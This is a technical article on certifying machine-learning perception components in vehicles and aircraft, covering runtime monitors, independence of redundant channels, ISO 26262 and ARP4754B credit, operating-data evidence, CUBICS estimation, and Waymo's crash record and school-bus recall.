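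Now suppose that half of the network's real errors occur in low sun, and that the glare also affects the monitor, which then misses 80 per cent of them. It still misses 1 per cent of the other half. The probability that the monitor misses a real error is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.405.

| | Independent monitor | Correlated monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Component failures per hour | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
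| Chance of a miss, given a failure | 0.01 | 0.405 |
| Dangerous failures per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Improvement over no monitor | 100 times | 2.5 times |

Improving the monitor in good light would hardly help. Even if it never missed an error there, the chance of a miss would still be 0.4. Adding a second monitor that doesn't depend on the camera would help far more.

The conditional probability is difficult to measure because the monitor must be tested on failures. By the rule of three, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1 failure in 10,000, developers need 30,000 independent failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of operation, and longer if the network failed less often. Artificial errors are quicker to produce, but they give an accurate estimate only if they resemble real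 ones, which they did not in the example.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Engineers can avoid this measurement if they have good reason to believe that the monitor never fails. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out the mathematics, building on a problem from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station's main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim they are free of faults. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down.

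If both channels are known to fail sometimes, nobody can simply multiply their failure probabilities. The chance that both fail on the same demand is:

P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same demands are difficult for both channels. Suppose 1 demand in 100 is hard, each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands, and neither fails on the rest. Each channel then has an overall failure probability of 10⁻³. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁶, but the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, even if the channels fail independently on each hard demand.

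Littlewood and Rushby replaced the second channel's failure probability with the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If channel A fails with probability p_A, and channel B is imperfect with probability p_B, then:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplication is valid here because perfection is a property of the whole program and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on a particular demand gives no further information about whether B contains a flaw. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

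Assessors don't know the two probabilities exactly, and a mistaken requirement could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes. With values they consider plausible, C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from C, and improving either channel would not reduce that half. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, proposed another way to handle uncertainty about p_A and p_B. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 per cent sure of the same for p_B, can be 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

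For a monitored aircraft system, the bound on the failure rate becomes M + F_A × p_B. F_A is the failure rate of the monitored component, p_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the component and monitor share, such as a sensor. A system whose network fails once in 1,000 hours could meet a target of about 10⁻⁶ failures per hour if p_B were 1 in 1,000 and M were much lower than the target.

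A learned detector can't earn this credit as a monitor because it has a known miss rate and is therefore certain to be imperfect. The bound then reduces to the monitored network's own failure rate, as if there were no monitor. The detector may still be useful, but developers have to go back to measuring how often it misses.

Writing the monitor in ordinary code solves only part of the problem. A program that rejects every image below a certain brightness could well be perfect software, but brightness would be a poor guide to whether the network is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby make this distinction, saying that "perfection" applies to the program, while the match between the monitored property and the real danger varies from case to case and has to be measured as reliability.

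### What measurements show

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should detect inputs outside a network's scope, which it defines as the set of inputs on which the network is correct. Inputs outside this scope are not the same as inputs unlike the training data. In one test, brightening the images by a factor of two reduced a network's accuracy from 94 to 80 per cent. If a detector rejected all the brightened images as unusual, four out of five rejections would be unnecessary.

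They then simulated a perfect detector of unusual images, using their knowledge of which data set each image came from, and tried it in 54 combinations of data and network. When the unusual images showed kinds of objects that the network had never learned, the detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on ordinary images. The results were worse when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or adversarial.

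A real monitor in the same study caught 75 per cent of errors on average, and about a third of its rejections were unnecessary. The researchers fitted it to the network's training images. When they first removed the few images that the network got wrong, the monitor caught 77 per cent of errors. These experiments used small photographs and house numbers, so the percentages don't transfer to cars or aircraft, but the difference between an unusual input and a wrong output applies to any network.

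Dario and colleagues trained a small YOLO network to detect runways, using synthetic images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted the network as wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images, where it missed the runway, drew a false box or placed the box too inaccurately. Besides the ODD check and the out-of-distribution detector, they used a monitor that compares the network's internal values for each box with those from correct detections in training.

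The paper reports each result as a share of all test images. The table converts these figures to show the results separately for images with wrong predictions and images with correct ones.

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD check | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
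| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other and together reject about half of the errors. According to the converted figures, they also reject two fifths of the correct images, so the error rate among the images the system keeps falls only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. The first two monitors reject nearly equal shares of wrong and correct images, as random rejection would.

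The monitors were deliberately simple, and the test for a correct box was strict. An ODD check is also meant to reject images from outside the approach cone, even if the network processes them correctly. But Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

They also added artificial disturbances to the test images. With the heaviest random noise, the network got 82 per cent of images wrong, and the out-of-distribution detector rejected every image. The monitor of internal values caught only 6 per cent of those errors, presumably because the noise disturbed the values it relied on. In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on 71 per cent of images, but the out-of-distribution detector rejected 95 per cent of all images. With a medium blur that imitates frosted glass, the same detector caught only 16 per cent of the errors. A monitor's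 score on one kind of disturbance is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

### The taxiing demonstration

Monitors do better when a conventional sensor can measure the dangerous condition directly. Collins Aerospace demonstrated this with Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, in a project under the Assured Autonomy programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. Cofer describes three monitors that estimated the same distance by conventional means:

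- The preferred monitor integrated the velocity signal from GPS.
- Another found the centreline in camera images with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The third, for use when neither of the others was available, integrated acceleration from inertial sensors.

Software selected the estimate with the highest confidence and commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The team generated this software from formal specifications, with a proof that it was correct. Slowing down helps because braking distance grows with the square of speed. It also gives the network time to recover and avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data, so that the aircraft could resume normal speed after a temporary problem.

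To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and maintained safety. This shows that the design can work against an obviously bad network, but the published slides give no failure rates, so they don't show how often it would miss a subtle error.

The three distance monitors are also less independent than they look on a system diagram, where they appear as three boxes. The vision monitor's estimate resets the position used by the GPS monitor, and either can supply the inertial monitor's starting point. If the vision monitor mistook a painted edge line for the centreline, the error could spread to the other two. A safety assessor would therefore have to examine the data passing between the monitors.

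Collins later used the same architecture for collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a network and a conventional backup planner that each compute a route around another aircraft. The monitor predicts where both routes would lead and selects one that keeps the aircraft well clear. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. The other aircraft's position came from its own radio broadcasts, so an incorrect broadcast could give the network, the backup planner and the monitor the same false position.

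Boeing has also tested ML-based taxiing and runway-safety systems on a Cessna Caravan in a project with EASA, according to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*.

### False alarms and the need for somewhere safe to go

A false alarm from a monitor usually causes a delay of only a few minutes on a taxiway, but it can be dangerous in flight. In May 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled violently. A monitor, working as specified, treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for that system, because implausible data was a poor indicator of the fault the monitor was meant to detect.

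Suppressing alarms has its own risks. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, but they favor monitoring how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of a false alarm.

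False alarms are a bigger problem when real failures are rare. If a landing network fails on 1 approach in 10,000 and its monitor raises a false alarm on 1 in 100, pilots will get about 100 false alarms for every real failure and may well learn to distrust the monitor. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts, but this delays the response to real failures. It also prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect, because consecutive images are similar and tend to cause the same false alarm.

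An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safer than carrying on. An aircraft on approach can usually abandon the landing and climb away, which doesn't require the camera. But fuel is limited and the glare that caused the alarm may still be there on the next attempt, so the aircraft eventually needs another way to land. A conventional instrument landing system is a good fallback, but the network is more useful at runways that don't have one, where the fallback is weaker.

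Stopping in a motorway lane can itself cause a crash. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car without a monitor would have one serious crash per million kilometres because of detection failures. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of these failures and stops the car reduces the figure to 0.1. If it also raises a false alarm every 1,000 kilometres, the car makes 1,000 unnecessary stops over the same distance. If 1 in 1,000 of these stops leads to a serious crash, that adds one crash and brings the total to 1.1, slightly more than without the monitor.

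Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to detect other traffic on the way, and it may no longer be able to. If the car hands over to a driver instead, UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. The fallback for a motorway system therefore needs a second set of sensors and software good enough to drive for at least ten seconds.

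### What credit the standards give

ASIL decomposition, defined in Part 9 of ISO 26262, allows carmakers to split a safety requirement between two redundant parts and develop each to a lower ASIL.

| ASIL of the original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| C | C and QM, or B and A |
| B | B and QM, or A and A |
| A | A and QM |

A network could therefore be rated QM, which requires only ordinary quality management, if a monitor carries the full ASIL. The network and monitor must be sufficiently independent, so developers have to analyse whether one fault could disable both or spread from one to the other. Each must also be able to meet the original requirement by itself.

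For a pedestrian detector, the second condition is easier to meet for false braking than for missed pedestrians. If the car must not brake hard for an object that isn't there, a limiter that allows hard braking only when a radar confirms an obstacle could meet the requirement alone, whatever the network outputs. But to meet a requirement that the car brake for pedestrians, the monitor has to find pedestrians itself. If a conventional monitor could do that at ASIL C, the car would have little need for the network.

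Decomposition reduces only the rigour that ISO 26262 requires in developing the network. It doesn't make a known miss rate acceptable, so developers still have to address that risk under ISO 21448.

Aviation's equivalent is in ARP4754B, the guidelines for developing aircraft systems. Littlewood and Rushby cite an example from an earlier edition, in which a level C operating channel with a level A monitor meets the requirements for a level A system. The current edition keeps this kind of option for catastrophic failure conditions, where one part can be at level A and the others no lower than C, or two parts can be at level B. Here too, the developer has to show that the parts are independent and that no single development error could cause the failure.

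EASA lets applicants use a suitably adapted ARP4754B to assign a level to a whole ML component, but it still bans lower levels for parts inside the component, such as two networks that back each other up. Bezzecchi and colleagues state the rule more broadly, saying that an ML component doesn't get a lower level merely because it belongs to a larger system. Under either version, a network that can cause a major failure doesn't drop to level D just because other equipment surrounds it.

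Interpretations could differ for a separate, verified monitor outside the ML component. Level C, EASA's current limit for ML components, is also the lowest level that ARP4754B allows for the second part of a catastrophic function. In principle, an applicant could therefore combine a level C network with a level A monitor. EASA's wording doesn't rule this out, but no published approval shows that EASA would accept it.

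Monitoring a network's output and switching to a traditional backup is one form of EASA's AI safety risk mitigation. It can make up for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but not in the safety assessment or information security. EASA acknowledges that detecting inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD) is much harder for images than for a few sensor values.

### Whether to certify the monitor in place of the network

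The strongest reason to certify the monitor is that existing standards work for it. Its requirements can be explicit, its code can be traced to them, and structural coverage or formal proof can reveal unintended functions. None of this evidence depends on the network's weights, so it remains valid after retraining. Manufacturers could correct a weakness in the network within weeks without repeating the whole safety argument. Certifiers would also spend their time on the condition that causes the accident, such as leaving the taxiway, instead of interpreting millions of weights.

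Cofer himself raises the main objection by asking whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because position is measurable without ML, and for collision avoidance if the other aircraft reports its position correctly. But developers often choose ML because nobody knows how to do the task with conventional software. A monitor for missed pedestrians has to perceive pedestrians, so it either relies on a sensor with its own weaknesses or becomes a second network. In his 2023 presentation, Cofer lists runtime assurance as one tool among several and expects complex vision systems to remain a challenge at the highest levels.

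The network's quality matters even with a perfect monitor, because the network determines how often the system needs the fallback, and each use carries some risk. Suppose one in 10,000 stops on a runway leads to an accident. With the same monitor, a network that forces a stop every 1,000 hours adds 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, while one that forces a stop every 10 hours adds 10⁻⁵. A certifier who looked only at the monitor would miss this difference, so the developers also need test results for the network.

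How much the safety argument relies on the monitor rather than the network should therefore depend on the hazard. If conventional sensors can measure the dangerous condition and the system has a safe fallback, the argument can rest mostly on the monitor, and the network's test results are needed mainly to show that alarms will be rare. Staying on a taxiway and limiting false braking are examples. For missed pedestrians, the argument still depends on how well the network and any second detector perform, and on how often both fail together. Developers can estimate the rate of joint failures only from real failures, and the monitors' logs are one source of these.

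## Operating data as evidence after release

Monitor logs are one kind of operating data, which are records gathered from systems in service and used to test or update safety claims. Car and aircraft makers had rules for using such records long before they used machine learning. Under those rules, a long history without failures counts as evidence of safety, on the assumption that the item hasn't changed during that time.

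### Credit for a good record

ISO 26262 allows a "proven in use" argument. To reuse a component developed before the standard or for another industry, a carmaker can analyse the component's field record instead of repeating the development process. The carmaker counts the incidents caused by the component that could have violated a safety goal, then shows that their rate is below a limit that depends on the ASIL. The German doctoral thesis *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation* (Schlummer, 2012) gives the limits from a draft of the standard's first edition. The last column of the table assumes 400 hours of driving a year, a common figure in the industry.

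| ASIL | Incidents per hour, at most | Hours needed without an incident | Cars needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 30,000 |
| B | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 300,000 |
| C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 300,000 |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 3 million |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same limits for ASIL C and D, but limits ten times as lenient for A and B.

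The standard requires fewer hours than the rule of three because it sets a confidence level of only 70 per cent. A component whose true incident rate is exactly at the limit has a 30 per cent chance of completing the required hours without an incident. One incident roughly doubles the hours needed, and four incidents multiply them by almost five.

Schlummer criticises the formula for assuming a constant incident rate, since complex electronics often fail more when they are new. He also finds it unclear which incidents had the "potential" to violate a safety goal. That problem is worse for a pedestrian detector. If the detector misses a woman waiting on the pavement, nothing happens, but she could have stepped into the road. A maker that counts only the misses that led to a near-collision will get a much lower rate than one that counts every miss.

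The maker also has to analyse every change to the component and its surroundings. New calibration data count as a change if they could affect a safety goal, and a network's weights can affect one. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) lists proven in use among five possible safety concepts for ML components. But it says that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining, because nobody can analyse the effects of retraining in fine detail.

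DO-178C accepts service history as an alternative way to meet some of its objectives. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study for the FAA, proposes minimum service periods. A component that could cause a failure condition by itself would need 10⁵ flight hours for level C, 10⁷ for level B and 10⁹ for level A, with no more than one failure in that time. A component that contributes only a tenth of the risk would need a tenth of the hours. These figures aren't FAA policy. They also make a weak test, because a component that fails three times as often as the target permits would still have about a 20 per cent chance of passing.

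At the time of the study, applicants were using service experience only for level D hardware, and not for software. Mutuel and her co-authors blame poor records and the lack of an agreed standard for how well a reliability model must fit the data. Differences between the old and new environments also disqualify many records. For example, an applicant has to check whether the software will receive a different range of inputs. A sign detector will receive different inputs at an airport with unfamiliar signs or lighting, even if the camera and image format are the same.

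They recommend planning for service history during design by building in functions that record the conditions of each failure and the operating time since the last reset. They warn that records collected without such a plan are unlikely to contain what a certifier needs.

### Indicators that can refute a claim

Operating data can also show that a safety claim is wrong, often long before there are enough operating hours to support it. UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, uses safety performance indicators to detect this. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led its drafting, describes an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developers have to treat the claim as refuted and find out why, even if nobody was hurt.

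Crash counts can be safety indicators, but crashes are rare and come too late. A developer can learn more quickly from how often the camera loses a pedestrian the radar still tracks, or how often the car brakes harder than planned.

The safety case for the invented pedestrian detector from the first section might assume 1 miss in 1,000 encounters by day and 1 in 50 at night, with nine tenths of encounters by day. The overall miss rate would then be 0.29 per cent, within a limit of 0.4 per cent. After release, reviewers watch randomly chosen night-time footage from the fleet until they have marked 1,000 separate encounters with pedestrians. The indicator's threshold is 30 misses. If the true night-time rate is 2 per cent, a sample will exceed the threshold by chance only about once in 100 times. If the true rate is 4 per cent, a sample will exceed it more than nine times in ten.

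The reviewers find 41 misses, or 4.1 per cent. The overall miss rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.041, or 0.5 per cent. The next table shows how this result affects the higher-level claims in the argument.

| Part of the argument | Before release | After the field sample |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence: test report | 2% missed at night | Still accurate for the test images |
| Assumption: the test images represent the ODD | Accepted | False for night, doubtful for day |
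| Claim: at most 2% missed at night | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: at most 0.4% missed overall | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians | Supported | Unsupported until the company acts |

If the same team chose the daytime test images in the same way as the night-time ones, the daytime images may be unrepresentative too. The company could switch the function off at night, which would reduce the assumed miss rate to 0.1 per cent. But it should sample daytime encounters before relying on that figure, and it would need about 3,000 without a miss to confirm it with 95 per cent confidence.

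### Assurance cases that change with the data

In a dynamic assurance case, software re-evaluates the claims as data arrive, so engineers don't have to trace each effect by hand. In 2025, Abeywickrama and colleagues designed a framework that combines formal verification, runtime monitoring and later updates in one such case.

Each claim in their diagram can carry machine-readable tags. One tag names the condition that a monitor should check, another sets a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, and a third estimates the cost of producing new evidence. If a monitor detects a violated assumption, or confidence falls below the minimum, the software reopens the claim. In the example above, it would reopen the night-time claim and attach the field sample. After a system update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which ones to prove again, test in simulation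 or review by hand, according to cost and importance to safety.

So far, Abeywickrama and his co-authors have built only the part that works before release. They demonstrated it on a simulated robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops when radiation becomes critical. One verification tool proved that the robot's safety controller can't get stuck, and another calculated probabilities such as the robot's chance of entering a forbidden zone. A plug-in turned the second tool's results into an assurance argument, and the researchers added the tags to it by hand. The robot has no learned component. The monitoring and update phases remain a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that they would work for a network whose evidence is mostly statistical.

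Such software can reopen only claims that are already in the case. If the case for a pedestrian detector contains no claim about people in wheelchairs, the software may not reopen any claim even when the detector misses a rising number of wheelchair users. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping a versioned specification of each component's assumptions and guarantees, and revising it together with the model, the training data and the evidence from operation. That would at least show which version of the network a record belongs to.

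### CUBICS and the estimation of failures by situation

The error in the example came to light because the company had a separate indicator for night. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, make this kind of separation systematic. They divide the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as rain at night, and count a component's successes and failures in each. With r successes and s failures, the method calculates:

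uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

estimated success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The estimate works as if the developers had already seen one success and one failure, so a situation with no data starts at 50 per cent, with an uncertainty of 1. Developers with better prior knowledge can start from a different value.

If the car's situation is uncertain, the method divides the observation between the possible situations. For example, if there is an 80 per cent chance that it is raining, a miss adds 0.8 failures to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The method then calculates an overall figure by weighting each situation by how often it occurs, and includes the uncertainties in the result.

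In a simulation of eight situations with known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles but remained more uncertain for rare situations. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the method's assumptions, because the simulated failures followed them. A more realistic trial used a YOLO detector and the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. The table shows the results for detecting people.

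| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear weather, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The first row alone does not show that the detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog. The method's own overall estimate is also 65.3 per cent, but with about 21 times the uncertainty, because it accounts for the situations with little data. The method counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone directly in front of the car, so these rates are not miss rates for a braking system.

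Herd and her colleagues use the fog result to argue for more data or a restriction on use. The numbers may justify a stronger conclusion. If the 22 people were independent observations, a detector that normally finds 65 per cent of people would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding five or fewer. But several of them may be in the same picture, which would weaken the evidence, and the formula for uncertainty doesn't account for such groups.

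Developers would face other problems with a real fleet. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, most of which would have hardly any data. The method also never discounts old observations, so successes from an earlier version could hide a decline. Finally, a fleet's recordings don't come with human-drawn labels as BDD100K does, so someone would have to add them.

BMW has used field data more selectively. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety framework for the company's first Level 3 system, which drives the car but can ask the driver to take over. The framework estimates the risk in each hazardous scenario by combining field data with designed experiments and expert knowledge, so the safety claim doesn't depend on field data alone.

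### Misses that nobody records

A detector's log contains only the people it found, so developers need another source, such as a radar or a human reviewer, to learn about the people it missed. That source also misses some people. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians cross in front of the fleet and the camera misses 50. If the radar also misses 30 of those 50, the combined log contains only 20 camera misses. The apparent miss rate is then about 2 per cent instead of the true 5 per cent, and collecting more data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

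*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains how analysts can label the decisions of a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, the next few seconds of the recording usually show whether that was right. If it intervenes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. When a car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented an accident or been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate the alternative, including how other road users would have reacted, so the label's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

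Many logs don't record what kind of failure occurred. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that lists only "four failures" would be the same if all four had been missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad calculated how much confidence an assessor can justify with and without this detail. They found that logs without it can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Their calculations assume the labels are correct, so labelling errors would add to the problem.

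Rare failures are hard to study because there are few of them. The AI Act's duty to monitor products after sale doesn't change this, because a manufacturer can analyse only the failures it knows about.

### What an update does to the record

Each retrained network starts with no operating record of its own. If 100,000 cars each drive 400 hours a year and receive a new network every month, each version collects about 3.3 million hours. With no incidents in that time, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 70 per cent confidence, which is 36 times the proven-in-use limit for ASIL C. The company could meet the limit by keeping each version in use for three years without an incident, but known weaknesses would also remain for those three years.

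Statisticians have looked for ways to use evidence from before an update to assess the updated system. Salako and Muhammad cite extensions of conservative Bayesian inference in which an assessor uses the old version's record and assumes the new version is an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for a neural network, because retraining can create new weaknesses as well as remove old ones.

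When a team replaces a network, its fleet recordings remain more useful as evidence than its accumulated operating hours. Before releasing a new detector, the team can run it on every difficult scene the fleet has recorded and compare its misses with the old detector's. This works well for detection, because the new detector's output does not change who is in the recorded scene. It works less well for planning, because a car that brakes earlier would have changed what happened next. The team also has to keep some recordings out of training for this comparison, because a network can do well on scenes it was trained on by memorising them.

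### Evidence that comes after exposure

A network has no service record before its first release, and the public bears the risk while the company collects one. Developers can reduce that risk by running the network in shadow mode, in which it processes real camera images but doesn't control the car. Herd and her colleagues suggest this as a source of data for their method. Developers can see what the network misses on ordinary roads, but not how the car would have behaved under its control. Human drivers also avoid some situations that an automated car might get into. For example, a person blinded by low sun slows down, so the recordings will contain few cases of a car approaching a crossing at full speed in glare.

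Companies can also release a system gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method by Peter Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with a small deployment and uses each period of safe operation to justify a larger one. Starting small limits the harm if the early safety estimate was wrong. But a small fleet collects evidence slowly, so companies competing for customers have a reason to expand before they have much evidence.

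### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a robotaxi company, has published more evidence of this kind than most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared the crash rates of its driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. For human drivers, they used crashes reported to the police and mileage from the same areas, left out motorways, and adjusted the figures to match where Waymo's cars drive. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

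Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes per mile that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark. They also had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, but there were so few of these that the confidence interval is wide, from 39 to 99 per cent. This is strong evidence that the cars injured fewer people than average drivers would have on the same streets.

Waymo's own researchers did the study. Outsiders can count the crashes from public reports but rely on the company for its mileage figures. The size of the adjustment for unreported crashes is disputable, but the study found large reductions too in crashes that deployed an airbag, which seldom go unrecorded. Critics also object to the benchmark of average human drivers, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without automatic braking. The UN rules instead compare an automated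 car with a competent and careful driver.

Koopman has argued that injury figures don't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have been more likely than not to cover that distance without a death. By September 2025 Waymo reported 127 million miles, less than half of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock had calculated would be needed in the most favourable case.

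The mileage also covers many software versions, so it is stronger evidence about how well Waymo has managed its fleet over several years than about the version now on the road. It provides little evidence about any single ML component, because the cars combine cameras, radar and laser sensors, and one sensor can detect what another misses.

### The school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, it came to light that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, a problem that good crash figures had not revealed. American traffic law generally requires drivers to wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 such cases since the start of the school year. Federal regulators had already opened an investigation in October, after a similar case in Atlanta. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles.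 The recall consisted of a software update that Waymo had finished installing in November.

None of these cases involved a reported injury, so they added nothing to the injury statistics. With an indicator tied to the claim "the car stops for school buses", a few confirmed violations would have been enough to refute that claim. The evidence in Austin came largely from bus-mounted cameras that the school district uses to catch human drivers who fail to stop. In a city without such cameras, the same violations might have gone unrecorded.

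The district also said that five of the cases happened in November, after Waymo had told it about software changes meant to solve the problem. Waymo therefore needed new observations of its cars encountering stopped school buses to show that the later version worked. Even a large fleet encounters stopped school buses only on school days, mostly in two short periods of the day.
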